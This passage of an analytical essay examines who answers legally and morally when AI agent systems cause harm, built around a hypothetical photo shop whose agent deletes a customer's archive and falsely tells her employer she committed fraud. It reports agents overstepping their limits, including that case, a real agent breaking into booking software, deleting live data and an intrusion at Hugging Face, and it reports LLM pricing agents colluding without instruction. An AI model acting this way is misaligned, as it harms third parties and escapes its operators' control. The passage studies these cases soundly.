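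Research on pricing is better evidence about unintended results. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues showed that Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error, can keep prices above the competitive level without any instruction to do so. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with language models. Two firms sell similar products for 300 rounds, and a separate agent sets each firm's price. Every unit costs 1 to make. In the simplest version, at prices $p_1$ and $p_2$, the first firm sells

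$$q_1 = 100 \times \frac{e^{4(2-p_1)}}{e^{4(2-p_1)} + e^{4(2-p_2)} + 1}$$

units. If each firm sets its best price given the other's, both charge about 1.47. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92, or 31% more.

Each agent had instructions to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation. The agents could communicate only through their prices. Across 42 runs with GPT-4, prices consistently settled above the competitive level, and under one of the two wordings the researchers tried, profits came close to those of a monopoly. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports the related result that agents divided several markets among themselves.

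Each pricing agent also wrote notes for its next round, much as the photo shop's model does. Fish and colleagues reset some runs and replaced the notes with a single sentence about avoiding price wars. The prices that followed were substantially higher. So a line in a notes file can change what a system does later, and a person can learn something useful by reading the file.

An August 2026 version of the study found the same pattern with the newer GPT-5.2. It also quotes Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who warned companies against pleading ignorance: "'The model did it' is not compliance."

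Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, extended this work to identical products, where the cheaper seller takes every customer. Agents that set a price every round, using prompts that included both sellers' prices from recent rounds, kept prices high when they faced each other. Agents that worked from summaries and revised their plans every 25 rounds moved toward the competitive price. The researchers conclude that an auditor who examines only the model and its prompt will miss part of the cause. A model maker could hardly have predicted which result a particular seller would get. The seller could have run a simulation to find out, but it would have had to guess which rivals it would face.

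The experiment most similar to the photo shop case is in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (September 2026). Zhang, Liu and colleagues studied scaffolds whose memory, instructions and tools keep changing through use. In their simplest example, one update adds Bob to a group of authorized people and another adds a bank account to the system's memory. An existing rule gives the group access to bank accounts. Either update alone is harmless, but after both, Bob can use the account.

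The study used one model, Qwen3-32B, and no attacker. For each pair of updates, it tested four versions of the system: the original, one with each update alone, and one with both. It kept the pair only if the first three versions were safe and still did their job. It did the same with sets of three updates, which counted only if every smaller combination was safe.

| Test set | Pairs that failed only together | Sets of three that failed only together |
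|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, banking tasks | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | Not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

The rates differ too much between test sets for any of them to serve as a general estimate, but the experiment does show that harmless changes can produce a harmful system without anyone intending harm. It also shows why checking is hard. Zhang and colleagues count every combination that takes at most one item from each of memory, instructions and tools, and at least two items in all. On its first night, with one line of notes, one instruction and two connectors, the photo shop's system has seven such combinations, which the freelancer could have checked in an afternoon. With thirty lines of notes it has 152, and no person added any of them.

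Splitting a task between AI agents can make harm more likely. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, wrote 300 computer tasks with harmless instructions. In 141 of them, the danger lay in the agent's own work, such as forwarding a document that contained passwords. Working alone, Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 62.4% of these tasks. When a scaffold divided each task between two copies of the model, one planning and one operating the computer, the figure rose to 87.9%. Ding and colleagues attribute the rise to the division itself, because a single step often looks harmless without the rest. They chose the tasks for their hidden dangers and counted a task as harmful if any of three runs caused harm, so these rates are far higher than an ordinary user should expect.

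*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) formally proves that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. It constructs two families of agents, $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_j$, each safe on every input when run alone. Together, $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_j$ are unsafe exactly when $i = j$. A supplier therefore cannot infer that the whole system will be safe from the safety of its own part. The proof doesn't rule out testing the whole system, which the paper treats as one bigger agent with the same limits on verification as any other.

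*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling the whole system in a closed environment, as it will run in practice, and letting it run for many rounds, because such failures take time to develop. The photo shop's failure took six weeks, so a two-week trial on invented customers would probably have found nothing.

### Foreseeing an act and foreseeing a kind of harm

The freelancer could not have learned from any of this research that the system would write to a particular customer's employer on a particular night. The research could only have confirmed the general danger that the vague instruction and broad permissions already suggested. The case for a responsibility gap depends heavily on whether such general knowledge is enough to justify blame.

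Ordinary moral judgment usually treats general knowledge of a risk as enough for blame. A driver who speeds past a school does not know which child will step into the road, and nobody thinks this excuses the driver. Matthias considers statistical knowledge only in a footnote, where he writes that if 97% of elevators run close to their best performance, this is no guarantee against errors and so does not help with responsibility. But blame does not require a guarantee of harm. In another footnote he allows that the elevator's manufacturer might answer for selling it without proper warning of its dangers. Given that concession, his argument shows at most that nobody is to blame for the specific act, and somebody may still be to blame for creating conditions that made such acts likely.

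People can also foresee more of these risks than they once could. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Hammond and colleagues had named seven risk factors for multi-agent systems by 2025. The EU's 2025 code of practice for makers of general-purpose models lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies they must evaluate, and Nugteren adds warnings from Singapore's government and the International AI Safety Report in 2026. She concludes that calling such risks unforeseeable "becomes less defensible" as combined systems become normal. Many of these warnings, however, concern interactions between agents. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) distinguishes such interactions from behavior that arises between one agent and its tools and memory, as in the photo shop's case.

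| Party | What it could have known by the end of 2024 | What it could also have known by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Models in a feedback loop can pursue a stated goal at other people's expense | Models often cause harm under harmless instructions, and more often when a scaffold splits the work |
| Scaffold maintainers | The same research, if they read it | Agents can rewrite their own standing text, as the Matplotlib agent may have done |
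| Storage and email companies | What their connectors permit | Agents have deleted live data, as at PocketOS |
| Freelancer | This system can delete archives and write to anyone | Agents with similar permissions have done serious damage |
| Shop | The instruction sets no limits, and the notes are there to read | News reports describe agents doing things their users never wanted |

The freelancer didn't need research to learn the most useful fact, because the permission to delete was visible in the connector's settings from the first day. The shop could have read the notes. Either could also have switched the system off, but the volunteers who maintain the scaffold had no means of stopping one particular shop, even if they had read every paper.

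If foreseeing the kind of harm is enough, then, the second premise is false for at least two people in the photo shop case. The premise is more plausible for a system that connects itself to new services at run time, where no person ever saw the full list of permissions. The law is also less settled for such systems. Srinivasan (2026) says existing liability rules include the principle that people cannot escape responsibility by pointing to an AI's autonomy, but she still asks legislators to settle how liability divides when agents from several developers combine without direct human authorization.

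### Replies that deny the gap

*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2020) denies that such a gap exists. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarizes Tigard's argument as two cases, neither of which contains a gap. If a human can be held responsible for what a machine did, that human is responsible. If no human can be, and the machine is not a fit subject of blame either, then it was a mistake to demand a culprit, just as it would be after a lightning strike.

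The second case supports most of Matthias's position, since he also thinks that blaming people who had no control would be unjust. The disagreement is over whether it is a problem that nobody is to blame. The comparison with lightning, which is not Tigard's, suggests why it might be. Nobody builds lightning or earns money from it, but the shop ran its system to save labor and would have kept the savings if all had gone well. Mukherjee and Chang call it an enterprise responsibility gap when an organization benefits from an AI system's actions but escapes liability for the harm. That seems a fair complaint even if no individual deserves blame.

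Other philosophers focus on the first case. Danaher describes Sven Nyholm's proposal to treat people who use autonomous machines like supervisors. A supervisor can be responsible for work that someone else did, and the owner of a trained animal can be responsible for what it does. The proposal fits the photo shop well, because the owner supervised the system for a while and then stopped.

Ezio Di Nucci goes further and denies that delegating ever reduces the delegator's responsibility. In an example that Danaher adapts from him, hospital managers let a machine decide how to divide the budget, and something goes wrong. They would have been responsible had they divided it themselves, and Di Nucci sees no reason why handing the decision over should change that. Danaher finds this too strong, because a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the resulting choice is bad. A manager who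 hires a well-qualified accountant is not to blame for every error in the accounts. But that defense needs some evidence that the manager chose with care, and the photo shop's owner never asked what the system could do.

A more radical way to fill the gap is to hold the system itself responsible. Christian List argues that some AI systems may be similar enough to group agents, such as companies, to bear a form of moral and legal responsibility. But a company can pay damages because it owns things, and it can change its conduct because people inside it respond to the penalty. The photo shop's system owns nothing, and because its parts belong to several firms, it is unclear what a court would be holding responsible once the freelancer had replaced the model.

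### Gaps that may be acceptable

Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and argues that some of them are welcome. Certain choices are tragic, in his view, because every option violates an important obligation. A doctor with two patients who both need the only ventilator faces such a choice. People who make these decisions can suffer badly from guilt, and others may blame them even though no better option existed. A machine does not suffer in this way, so giving it the choice can spare a human the burden, but only if people do not then look for a human to blame.

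He limits the argument to tragic choices where people have good reason to trust the system and to think that it takes the competing values into account. He responds to the objection that companies could use their machines to escape blame by arguing that people should decide openly, in advance, whether a choice is really tragic and worth delegating.

The photo shop's case meets none of these conditions. The owner could have sent another letter, so chasing the late payment was not a tragic choice. Nobody deliberated about letting the system decide whether to accuse a customer of fraud, because nobody knew that the decision would come up. Danaher's argument may justify some responsibility gaps in hospitals, but it does little to excuse a business whose system harmed a stranger while saving money.

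### Paying the victim without finding fault

Matthias deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together, which may make the gap look larger than it is. Danaher reports that a European Commission study of self-driving vehicles distinguishes having nobody to blame from having nobody to explain the harm in public and having nobody to pay for it. Each of these problems can exist without the others, and the customer needs $60,000 whether or not anyone is to blame.

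A no-fault compensation fund would pay the person harmed without anyone having to prove who was careless. Matthias notes that society already spreads the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. Danaher suggests social insurance funds for serious harm that nobody anticipated. Mukherjee and Chang propose separate funds for particular sectors, modeled on the US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which pays people injured by vaccines out of a tax on each dose. They would use these funds for widespread, smaller harms, but lean toward strict liability for high-impact uses, with reduced liability for firms that can document good practice.

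The customer would not have to find out which company's part produced the email, or sue a freelancer who has no money. She would still have to show that an automated system caused the loss. A vaccinated person usually has a record of the injection, but someone whose employer received a false warning may not know what sent it.

Raising the money would also be harder than with vaccines. Each vaccine has few makers, and the government can tax each dose. In the photo shop's system, the scaffold is free, and the storage and email services have many uses unrelated to AI. A charge on calls to language models would be simpler to collect, but people who run models on their own computers would avoid it.

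The larger problem is that a shared levy gives each shop little reason to prevent losses. Suppose 10,000 shops run such systems and each year one of them causes a $60,000 loss, which a levy of $6 per shop covers. Suppose a yearly check of permissions costs $2 and halves the risk. If every shop made the check, the levy would fall to $3, and each would pay $5 in total. But a shop that makes the check alone pays $2 more and lowers everyone's levy by a small fraction of a cent, so a shop that considers only its own costs will not make it.

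A fund can reduce this problem by charging more for systems that have permission to delete data or write to strangers. It can also pay the customer first and then recover the money from anyone who was clearly careless. The second method brings back the inquiry into fault, but the customer no longer has to wait for its result. With either method, someone who knows what the system did still has to clear her name by explaining to her employer that the accusation was false.

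## The view that whoever assembles or runs the system answers for it

A compensation fund is most useful when nobody can work out who was at fault. Many lawyers and officials think that fault is usually easy to establish in cases involving AI. In the photo shop's case, the owner approved an instruction with no limits, the freelancer gave a program the power to delete archives and write to strangers, and the shop would have kept any savings. On this view, people who set a machine to work for their own benefit answer for what it does in the course of that work. Courts already have rules for such cases, and those rules still apply when the software is called autonomous.

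### Negligence

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and liability, restates California's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or themselves. To win, the customer must show that a defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her loss, and that this kind of loss was foreseeable.

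| | Against the shop | Against the freelancer |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | It held her pictures and took her money | No contract with her, but built the system that handled her data |
| Breach | Set no limits and stopped reading the notes | Left deletion switched on and let the program write to anyone |
| Foreseeability | The notes recommended removing large archives | The connector's settings showed the power to delete |
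| Cause | An owner who read the notes might have stopped it | With deletion off, the archive would have survived |

The American judge Learned Hand reduced the question of breach to a comparison in 1947. Someone is careless who skips a precaution when its burden $B$ is smaller than the size of the loss $L$ times the probability $P$ that the precaution would prevent it:

$$B < P \times L.$$

In the example of the 10,000 shops, the $2 check of permissions lowers each shop's yearly chance of causing a $60,000 loss by 1 in 20,000. The check prevents an average of $3 in losses a year, so a shop that skips it is careless. That shop may have to pay for a loss the check would have prevented, so skipping it costs the shop an average of $3 a year. Each shop therefore has a reason to spend the $2 even if no other shop does, which a flat levy would not give it. In the photo shop, the precautions would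 have cost even less, since switching off deletion takes about a minute.

Foreseeability is less of an obstacle in court than in the philosophers' debate, because judges generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. Lost data is an obvious risk of a program that can delete data. A false accusation of fraud is less obvious, and the freelancer could reasonably object that payment reminders don't usually lead to one. The customer would answer that a program that can write to anyone about debts can send false statements to the wrong person.

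The defendants might also argue that the model's reply, which no person wrote, broke the causal chain between their decisions and the harm. Such arguments tend to fail when the risk of the intervening event is what made the conduct careless. For example, someone who lets a dangerous dog off its leash can't avoid responsibility by arguing that the dog decided to bite.

Her lost pay is the harder part of the claim. Courts in many countries hesitate to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence when the claimant has suffered no injury to body or property. She would probably have a better chance of recovering the $40,000 by suing for defamation, which covers false statements that damage a reputation. The shop could also try to reduce the $20,000 by arguing that a careful customer keeps copies of her pictures.

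When the defendant was careful, some victims also receive no compensation under negligence law. If all 10,000 shops made the check, one of them would still cause a $60,000 loss every two years, and the customer who suffered it might be unable to prove carelessness. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

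### Choosing and supervising a helper

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* is a 2006 summary of American law on acting through others, by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It is not binding, but courts often follow it. Under its rules, people who act through an agent are liable for harm caused by their own carelessness in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling that agent. "Agent" here has its old legal meaning of a person who agrees to act on someone's behalf and under that person's control.

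The freelancer is at least a person, so a court could ask how the shop chose them, for example whether they had ever connected a language model to live customer data, and the owner would need some answer. If the freelancer worked too independently to count as an agent, a similar rule covers careless hiring of contractors.

The rule applies to the software only by analogy, but the analogy is close. A manager would be careless to find an employee's memo proposing to remove large archives and still keep the employee on with the same keys. A manager who had stopped opening memos, as the shop's owner did with the notes, would not be in a much better position. The freelancer's liability depends on the contract. If the job ended when the system went live, the freelancer only had to select the parts, not supervise them.

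The operator who left an agent running after it had attacked Scott Shambaugh would do badly under the same test.

### Vicarious liability

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer hired and supervised carefully. Applied to AI, this rule would cover victims whom negligence law does not. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, wants the law to treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company is already responsible for the errors of writers it hires and bound by the contracts its human agents sign. If companies were less responsible for software than for people, Schneier argues, they would have a reason to replace people with software to avoid liability.

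Existing doctrine does not quite allow courts to treat an AI system as its operator's agent or employee. The *Restatement* limits agents to persons, including companies, and its commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even when the program malfunctions in ways nobody anticipated. Vicarious liability also requires a wrong by the employee, and a program has no legal duties to breach. A court would have to imagine a human in the program's place and ask whether that human would have committed a wrong.

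The comparison with a human is easy to make for the photo shop. A human debt collector who destroyed a customer's pictures and falsely linked her to payment fraud while trying to collect the shop's money would have wronged her, and the shop would owe her compensation even if it had chosen the collector well. The freelancer employed nobody and would not be liable on this ground. The comparison also prevents the shop from passing the whole claim to the freelancer. It might otherwise try to, because clients are not usually liable for an independent contractor's carelessness.

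People who call AI a tool and people who call it an employee name the same defendant, but they differ on what the injured person has to prove. She must show that the defendant was careless if the AI is treated as a tool, but not if it is treated as an employee.

### California's ban on one excuse

California's AB 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*) took effect on January 1, 2026. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

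The ban removes an argument that, as far as the California Senate Judiciary Committee could find, no defendant had used successfully. The committee's one example of an attempt came from Canada. Plaintiffs still have to prove every element of their case, and one of the bill's own supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, wrote that the bill would not make a case any easier to prove.

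The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because a court might read it as excluding all evidence about an automated system, including evidence of someone else's fault. According to a later California Legislature analysis, Senate amendments of September 2, 2025 clarified which defenses remain. Under the final text, a defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The photo shop could still blame the freelancer, and the freelancer could blame the storage company's connector, but no defendant could argue that the deletion was the system's own act and therefore nobody's responsibility.

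That supports holding people responsible for AI, but it gives weaker support for holding the operator in particular responsible, because the words "developed, modified, or used" apply equally to the model maker and the shop.

### Ferguson and the tool

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) reports that at a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026, he objected to describing AI agents as actors that "break loose" with wills of their own. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) quotes his remark that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He added that companies had described systems as beyond human control when the audit trails, the step-by-step records of what a system did and on whose orders, showed the systems following instructions.

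These were conference remarks and are not legally binding. The FTC itself enforces the law against unfair or deceptive practices, so the photo shop's customer could not sue under it. The agency does appear to be acting on its chairman's opinion, since Zweifel-Keegan mentions reports of a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR.

Interpretations differ on which companies Ferguson had in mind. Reuters took the remarks to be about developers who instruct their own agents, as OpenAI did. Hennis thinks the same logic applies to anyone who gives an instruction, often the staff of the business that uses the agent. In one of Hennis's examples, a sales team lets an agent merge duplicate customer records, and it merges the records of two different customers. The developer answers for any fault in how the agent matches records, and the team answers for granting access without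 a review step. Ferguson's record fits this reading fairly well. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC penalized Rytr, the maker of a writing tool that could produce fake reviews, because he thought it wrong to punish a developer for what others might do with a general-purpose tool.

His comparison works best when the instruction and the act are close together. The photo shop's audit trail would show an instruction to keep balances and storage costs down, followed six weeks later by an accusation of fraud. Whether the accusation carries out the instruction depends on how broadly one reads the instruction. The shop is more plausibly at fault for giving such a broad instruction than for ordering the accusation.

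### Two rulings on what a company's software wrote

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for mourners. It replied that travelers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. Another page on the site gave the correct policy, which did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay him C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

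Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot, but did not explain why. The phrase "separate legal entity", which Schneier and many others attribute to the airline, is tribunal member Christopher Rivers's description of that argument. Rivers held that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate.

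The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. It offered no evidence about what kind of chatbot it used and never produced the contract terms it relied on. Rivers's approach carries over to an assembled system because he never asked who had built the chatbot. A customer could claim from the business she had dealt with, regardless of any dispute between that business and its suppliers. However, the legal claim in the case, negligent misrepresentation, protects people who rely on a false statement. The deletion was not a statement, and the photo shop's customer did not rely on anything, although her employer did.

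A German case more closely resembles the fraud warning. In LG München I (2026), dated May 28, a Munich regional court ruled on AI Overviews, the summaries that Google displays with its search results. The summaries had wrongly linked two publishers to scams and shady business practices, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The court held Google directly liable because the summaries were its own content, and denied it the protection that European law gives to companies that merely host or find other people's material.

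PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's reasons. The summaries used original wording and contained claims that appeared in no source, and treating them as search results would have left the victims without a remedy. The court prohibited Google from repeating the false claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. Google responded that its summaries reflect what is already on the web, and Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reports that it plans to appeal.

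The photo shop's program also composed a false claim found in no source and delivered it under a company's name. If nobody were responsible for the employer's letter, the customer too would have no remedy. But the German order only forbids repeating the claim, and she needs compensation for the harm the message has already done. Google had also trained the model, run it and published the result, so the court did not have to choose between a model maker and an operator. The shop and its model maker are separate, so each could cite the judgment against the other.

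### Crimes that require intent

In criminal law, it still matters that no human ordered the act. The central offenses in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, require intentional access to a computer without authorization. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a Justice Department rule that prosecutors must be ready to prove the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the Hugging Face intrusion would read like an indictment with a confession in it if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that, as things stand, he would not be looking at a charge under the act.

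Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, disagrees. Kajunju argues that only the first company whose agents did this could plead ignorance, because by the third or fourth time everyone knows what the agents can do. This seems right as an argument about negligence. It is weaker as an argument about crime, because a company can know that agents sometimes break into computers without knowing that its own agent is breaking into a particular computer today.

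Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, see a way around the problem in the act's provision on reckless damage. They argue that a company may be reckless if it disables safeguards and leaves a capable model connected to outside networks, and they cite the 1991 decision that upheld Robert Morris's conviction for a self-copying program that spread further than he had planned. But the provision still requires intentional access, even when the damage is only reckless, and Morris had written his program to enter other people's computers. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

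Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) separates cases by the operator's intent. An operator who tells an agent to hack is as guilty as one who hacks with any other tool. If the agent does something nobody could have anticipated, intent is very hard to prove. Vague instructions fall in between, and those cases may depend on the doctrine of willful blindness. Under a 2011 Supreme Court decision, it covers people who believe a fact is probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The photo shop's owner merely lost interest in the notes, which is carelessness rather than willful blindness. The program also used the shop's own storage account and order records, so it probably didn't break into anything.

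A civil dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity shows how a warning can change a company's legal position. Perplexity's browser shopped on Amazon with customers' passwords, and Amazon alleged that Perplexity continued after Amazon told it to stop. A court found Amazon likely to win on some of its claims and ordered a halt, but as of July 2026 the order was on hold pending an appeal. Alston & Bird point out that the court looked at Perplexity's conduct after the warning, not at whether a human had directed each visit.

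Legislators are trying to make intent matter less. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make both operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Ohm urged strict liability where agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Neither proposal would help the photo shop's customer, who lost pictures and wages but was not hacked.

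### When the software picks its own partners

The main objection to holding the assembler or operator responsible is that some systems assemble themselves. Srinivasan describes a coordinating agent that splits up a request and passes the pieces to other companies' agents, which it selects at run time. No human chose that combination, she argues, so the chain of authorization breaks, and the operator may not even know which agents took part. She adds that AB 316 leaves unclear which company loses the autonomy defense.

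The statute denies the defense to every defendant who developed, modified or used the AI, so if three companies' agents cause harm together, none of the three can use it. The statute leaves open how they divide the damages. Each may still present evidence of the others' fault, and presumably will.

Suppose the photo shop's scaffold had searched an online directory, found a debt-collection agent run by a company the owner had never heard of, and given it the customer's file, and that agent had then written to the customer's employer. Defenders of this view would reply that somebody turned on the directory search. That person could have limited it to approved services or required a human to confirm each new one, and by 2026 had ample published warning that combinations of agents can do harm that none would do alone. On this view, that person is responsible for the choice of agent, just as a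 shopkeeper would be responsible for giving a customer's file to the first debt collector in the phone book.

The phone book comparison can also help the shop. A client who carefully chooses an independent debt collector is not usually liable for the collector's wrongs. If the law treated the outside agent's company as such a contractor, the customer would have to find and sue a firm whose name might appear nowhere in her correspondence. The shop would still have to show that it chose with care, which is difficult when a program made the choice in under a second.

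The reply is weakest where nobody knowingly made the choice. An update to the scaffold might switch on the directory search by default months after the freelancer's job had ended, and the shop would have decided, at most, to leave automatic updates on. One solution Srinivasan offers legislators is a rebuttable presumption that the coordinating agent's developer bears the main responsibility. This would put the burden on whoever set the default, which in the photo shop's case means volunteers who charge nothing.

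### The operator who cannot check

Courts in negligence cases have rarely excused people for being personally unable to judge a risk. The owner of a photo shop who cannot review code might therefore still be held responsible for a program, though this may seem harsh. In an English case of 1837, a man named Menlove built a haystack near his neighbor's cottages and ignored warnings that it might catch fire. It did, and the cottages burned. He argued that he had acted to the best of his own judgment, but the court held him to the standard of a person of ordinary prudence.

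A prudent person who cannot judge a risk takes advice, and the owner did that by hiring a freelancer. Courts would expect the freelancer to have the skill of a competent member of the trade. That leaves the owner with duties that need no technical skill, such as listing what the program must never do and reading a file written in plain English. If a court found that only the freelancer had been careless, the customer would win a judgment against the freelancer, who has no money.

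Skill also does little to help an operator who lacks the facts. PocketOS was a software company, but its founder says it did not know that a token for managing internet domains could delete its production data. Alston & Bird advise businesses to list their agents, decide which systems each may reach and monitor what it does. A business can follow that advice only as far as its suppliers disclose what their products can do. The shop and the freelancer also could not easily have measured how often the rented model responds to a vague instruction with a harmful shortcut, whereas the company that trained the model could have run that test thousands of times before renting it out.

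## The view that the maker of the model answers for it

Without a language model, the photo shop's system would have been a timer, a text file and a few connectors, which would never have produced a letter to a customer's employer. The model supplied the ability to turn a vague instruction into a new plan, and the company that trained it charges for that ability. On this view, the company should pay when such a plan hurts somebody. It can test and limit its model more cheaply than its customers can, and an injured outsider has little chance of proving that the company was careless, because she cannot see inside its laboratory. Many who argue this way want strict liability, under which she would not have to prove carelessness.

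### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, a party economists call the least-cost avoider. The rule aims to minimize the combined cost of accidents and precautions, so it does not depend on who behaved badly.

In the example of the 10,000 shops, one customer a year loses $60,000 if nobody takes precautions. A $2 check by every shop costs $20,000 in total and halves the risk, which saves $30,000. Suppose the model maker could also halve the risk for $5,000 a year by testing its model on vague instructions about debts and training it to ask a person before deleting anything. The maker would then be the least-cost avoider. With the risk already halved, the shops' checks would save only another $15,000 and still cost $20,000, so they would no longer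 be worth making.

The conclusion depends on the $5,000, which is an invented figure. At $25,000, the shops could prevent the harm for less than the maker could. But a precaution inside the model protects every system built on it, not just the one shop that a permission setting would protect. The maker is also better placed to measure the risk. Ding and colleagues needed only 300 computer tasks to show that a leading model often caused harm when given harmless instructions, and a maker could run such tests on every version before selling it.

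A separate argument for holding the maker responsible is that fault is hard to prove. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that requiring proof of negligence or a defect is "an impossible burden", because the decisions about design, training and safety stay hidden inside a few laboratories. "Impossible" is too strong, since courts can order a company to hand over documents. But for a $60,000 claim, the experts needed to interpret the training records could easily cost more than the claim is worth.

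### Strict liability and the amount of risky activity

Negligence and strict liability both give a company a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, but they treat the remaining harm differently. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity people undertake, while negligence mostly does not.

Let $b$ be what a year of unattended running is worth to a shop, $c$ the cost of reasonable care, and $pL$ the average loss that remains despite that care. Society gains from the activity only if

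$$b > c + pL.$$

With the yearly check, $c$ is $2 and $pL$ is $3, so unattended running has to be worth more than $5 to the shop to justify its total cost. Under negligence, a shop that makes the check owes nothing for the remaining losses, so it will run the system if doing so is worth more than $2. If it is worth $4, the shop gains $2 a year and its customers lose an average of $3. If the model maker were strictly liable, it would add the $3 to its price, and that shop would go back to sending reminders by hand. A shop that valued the system at $20 would keep it, and the model maker would compensate the rare victim. This is the economist's answer to Hawthorne's question about risks that reasonable care cannot eliminate.

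Strict liability for the shops would have the same effect in theory, because each shop would take the $3 into account. The argument therefore supports strict liability more clearly than liability for the model maker. The reason to hold the maker liable instead is that few shop owners would know about a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000, and some would go bankrupt before paying $60,000. A company that received claims from all 10,000 shops could estimate the risk and include it in the price.

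### Acts for which nobody would be liable

Strict liability would also cover harm that existing rules may miss. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for changes that would make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

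Such a gap can open when four conditions hold together:

1. An agent does something that would be a legal wrong if a person did it knowingly.
2. The operator did not intend the act and took reasonable care.
3. The model maker also took reasonable care, or nobody can prove that it didn't.
4. Nobody is vicariously liable, because the agent has no legal duties to breach.

The fourth condition is a central point in LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, which argues that the law could give AI agents duties of their own. If an agent breached a duty, the person or company it acts for could then be liable. That would often be the operator, so closing the gap this way would not necessarily make the model maker liable.

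A small Australian case shows how a gap in accountability might arise. A man left his AI agent to book him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took away another customer's place, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). A human assistant who did that would probably have broken the law. If neither the man, who had asked only for a place, nor the model maker had reason to expect a break-in, it is hard to say whom the customer who lost her place could sue.

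The photo shop does not fall into this gap, because its owner and its freelancer were probably both careless. A shop that made every sensible check and still harmed a customer might fall into it. The gap should shrink over time, since each published incident makes the next one easier to foresee. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, although he favors strict liability for the gravest harm, told senators that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" to handle new situations. However, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still finds essential gaps in December 2026, especially for companies that develop models.

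### A model bill for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a draft law that any US state legislature could adopt. It would declare the development, training and release of the most powerful models an abnormally dangerous activity. American courts already classify blasting this way, so people who blast rock must pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were.

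The rule would apply to a company that has directed a training run of more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and controls a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm. Catastrophic harm means at least one of the following:

- 100 or more deaths
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage within twelve months

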